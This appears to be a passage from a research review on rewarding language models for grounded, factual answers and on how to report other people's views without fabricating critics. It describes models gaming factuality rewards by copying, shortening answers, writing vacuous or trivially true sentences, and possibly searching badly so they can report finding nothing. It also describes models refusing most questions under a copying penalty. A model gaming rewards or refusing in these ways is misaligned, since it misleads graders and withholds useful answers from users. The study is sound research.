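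Rewarding models for supported sentences can also make their answers worse. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. Training raised this share from 87.1% to 98.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, mostly because the model copied from the passages and wrote less. Its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of reference answers that it reproduced fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

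When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were *vacuous*. They call a sentence vacuous if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Some refusals were probably also counted as vacuous, since a refusal often just restates the question.

Pham and colleagues propose giving credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. They score each sentence separately, so an empty sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five question sets, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

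This method treats uncheckable claims like false ones and gives them no credit. Its rule on vacuous sentences could also help with false presuppositions. If a user asks what Varden's critics say, the model gets no credit for writing "Varden has critics", because that follows from the question. But the honest sentence "These articles mention no critics" may also get no credit, because no passage states it. A developer who wants models to report an absence of critics would have to reward that separately.

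### Rewards for factual long answers

When a model answers from memory, the grader has to look for evidence itself. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore for this at Meta. If a search supports $F$ of the $T$ claims that VeriScore extracts from an answer, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

The answer gets a bonus if another model rates it above an answer from the original model. After training, the average share of supported claims in Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

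The main part of this reward penalizes an uncheckable claim only if VeriScore extracts it. Suppose an answer about Varden contains 20 extracted claims, 14 of them supported. The main part of its reward is 14/21, or 0.67. If the model adds that Reyes called the mayor too close to developers, and the search finds nothing, the reward drops to 14/22, or 0.64, just as it would for a false claim. But VeriScore skips claims that Song and colleagues consider unverifiable. It might skip "observers see her as a friend of developers", which would leave the reward at 0.67.

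*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. An answer scored 1 if a checker found no contradiction between it and the retrieved web pages, and 0 if it found any. This reward doesn't penalize uncheckable claims, which seems to encourage models to invent critics.

The results are more reassuring. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). The rest, which include claims that lacked support, fell from about 21 to 5. This is probably because a single contradiction forfeits the whole reward, so every doubtful date or place is a risk. Citing an unnamed critic carries almost no such risk, because web pages rarely contradict the claim. The researchers also left out training questions for which they had fewer than three web pages,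 which probably excluded most questions about people as obscure as Varden.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates rewards without live searches, based on how many facts from a prepared checklist an answer covers and a second model's estimate of whether the answer's claims are true. Invented critics wouldn't be on the checklist, but the second model might still rate claims about them as likely to be true.

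All these gains need independent confirmation. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same small model, none made it substantially more factual. But they gave Meta's method only a tenth of the published training, so its failure here is weak evidence about the full version.

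They also had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its rejections. A model trained on these verdicts would be penalized for many claims that do have support.

### When the vague version scores best

A simple example shows how a reward could encourage vagueness. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a supported claim, loses 2 for a contradicted one and gets 0 for an uncheckable one. It has a 60% chance of being right that Councillor Reyes accused the mayor of favouring developers. If the grader can settle this either way (by asking Reyes, say), naming him earns on average

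$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.2$$

The grader can't settle whether unnamed "critics" have accused her, so the vague version earns 0 and beats the named one. The developer might respond by charging half a point for uncheckable claims:

| What the model writes | Average reward if uncheckable claims are free | Average reward if they cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes has accused her of favouring developers. | −0.2 | −0.2 |
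| Critics have accused her of favouring developers. | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nothing about criticism | 0 | 0 |

When uncheckable claims carry no penalty, the vague sentence scores the same as saying nothing, and even a small bonus for completeness would make it the best choice. With a penalty, the model scores highest by leaving the claim out. It should name Reyes only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

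The charge has a cost, which is that the model will also leave out real views that are hard to find. Suppose the model learned about Reyes's accusation from a page that has since disappeared, and is certain of it. This time the grader can only search. It finds support with probability $s$ and otherwise treats the claim as uncheckable. The average reward is

$$s - 0.5(1 - s)$$

This is positive only if $s$ is more than one-third. A model trained this way would therefore omit any true view that the grader has less than a one-in-three chance of finding. It would still include most officials' views, because officials speak on the record, but it would leave out complaints that tenants made at a meeting without minutes.

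Rewarding the model for writing "I found no record of criticism" might work better. The system can log the model's searches, which makes this statement easy to check, unlike a claim about what people have said. But the model might learn to search badly and then truthfully report that it found nothing, so the grader would have to run some searches of its own.

### Evidence that training makes answers vaguer

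Several experiments show that models write emptier or more general text under rewards like these. In the clearest example, Pham and colleagues found that the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4% when they penalised copying. The share still rose to 28.5% when they instead used a restraint that kept the model close to its original behaviour.

When researchers at Meta trained a model with a reward that counted only accuracy and detail, 74.5% of the claims in its answers were supported. But a judge model preferred those answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time, and the researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated the scores. In an early experiment, for example, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. Adding a bonus for answers that another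 model preferred largely fixed this.

A model trained with VeriScore, for comparison with the contradiction-based reward, behaved similarly. It tended to write high-level, trivially true statements. In the same work, rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict made the model drift towards correct but less relevant statements.

There is good evidence that models make safer statements when a reward favours them. But these experiments measured claims of every kind, so it is still only a prediction that a model would switch from a named source ("Reyes") to an unnamed one ("critics"). The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model with and without a penalty for uncheckable claims, then having each copy summarise a closed document set. Counting the named, unnamed and invented sources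 in the summaries would show whether the penalty works.

### What instructions can achieve without training

Instructions are much cheaper than training, and many developers and users have no other option. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 45% trained a model, while most relied on prompts. They consider it an open question which behaviours prompts alone can achieve.

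With older or smaller models, prompts often achieved little:

- In the quote-tuning experiments, telling the model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised the share of matching text from 34.9% to 36.2%, compared with 54.5% after training.
- Qwen3-8B rarely said "I don't know", even when told to do so if it was uncertain. It got 71.2% of the questions wrong on PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things. After training with the contradiction-based reward, it declined 55.2% of the questions and got 26.8% wrong.
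- In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), asking an untrained model for a higher level of factuality didn't consistently produce it. Training taught the model to include only facts that it was sufficiently confident in, at some cost in information.

GopherCite's results are less one-sided. On requests for explanations, a prompted model succeeded 20.7% of the time when it wrote its own supporting quotations and 42.1% when a separate program picked the quotation afterwards. The trained model's first answer succeeded 46.3% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 42.1% result. The larger gain, to 66.9%, came from writing 16 answers and choosing the one that the second model scored highest.

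Prompts seem to work better when a model already has the skill and only needs to be told which task to do. The large models in the 2026 test with medical guidelines copied quotations almost perfectly when told to. Nguyen and Salim found that telling models not to check facts made them much better at acknowledging people's false beliefs. An instruction to name sources may therefore work well when the model has documents to consult. It is less likely to help a model answering from memory, which may be unable to distinguish a critic it learned about from one it is making up.

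Tools that require citations performed poorly at first but have improved. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only 14% of the references that ChatGPT suggested existed. It also reports that cited pages fully supported just 51.5% of what four AI search engines wrote. In a small sample from 2025, the citation-based tool NotebookLM made errors in fewer of its answers about the TikTok documents than ChatGPT and Gemini did. Requiring citations can't guarantee that a source supports the sentence it is attached to, but it gives readers something to check.

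### Developers' rules and tests of balance

AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to assert only what it believes to be true and to convey how uncertain it is. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their holders would accept. OpenAI similarly asks its models, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, to express uncertainty and to describe significant views on contested topics fairly, especially views with reliable support.

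A model that followed these rules perfectly wouldn't invent critics. In practice, the goal of balance could conflict with honesty when a model has no information about opponents.

Training on tests of political even-handedness could make fabrication worse by rewarding models for inventing opposing views. In one such test, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a model grades answers partly on whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives. If a grader like this is given only the answer, "critics argue that the policy would raise rents" earns the same credit whether or not any such critics exist.

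A good reply to this worry is that the topics in these tests usually have real opponents. A model asked about abortion or gun control can name organisations on either side and cite what they have published, so it doesn't have to invent anyone. The risk is greater for local or obscure topics, such as Varden's planning policy, where the model may have learned to present both sides but have no real opponents to report.

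A model can also present a counterargument without attributing it to anyone. The sentence "One argument against the policy is that it would raise rents" can be fair and useful even if nobody has made that argument. A test of whether a model's answers are balanced should therefore give an unattributed argument as much credit as an attributed one, and deduct points if the model attributes an argument to people it can't identify.

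### A standard for reporting other people's views

Four rules would prevent most of the fabricated attributions described so far:

1. Name the source, or say that you found none. If the source is a private person, pointing to the document may be enough.
2. Match quantity words to the evidence. Two letters justify "two residents" but not "most residents".
3. Mark inferences as inferences. A guess about what people would object to isn't a report that they have objected.
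4. If a question assumes something that you have no evidence for, say so before answering.

Suppose a user asks, "What are the controversies about Ilse Varden?", and a model answers:

> Critics have accused her of favouring developers, and local media reported a backlash. Most planning experts consider her policy a mistake.

Now suppose it has access to the same records as in the earlier checking example, including both local news archives and the council transcripts. By these rules, it could write:

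> I didn't find any controversies about Varden. Neither of the town's two news outlets has reported a backlash, and I found nobody accusing her of favouring developers. The closest I found was Councillor Tom Reyes's remark at the 4 March council meeting: "She has hardly ever turned a developer away." He may have meant it as a criticism. I found no survey of planning experts about her policy. People who oppose new building might object to the eleven permits she approved last year, but that is my guess, and I haven't seen anyone say it.

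This version is several times longer, and people often prefer short answers. A model could give a user in a hurry only the first two sentences. A model without search could write, "I don't know of any controversies about her, but I have very little information about Port Ellery."

The rules also apply when the criticism is real. If the Harbour Street tenants' group had objected to the permits in a letter to the *Gazette*, the model should name the group and the letter. Writing "some critics" instead would make a true claim harder to check, and omitting the objection for fear of an error would hide a real complaint from the reader.
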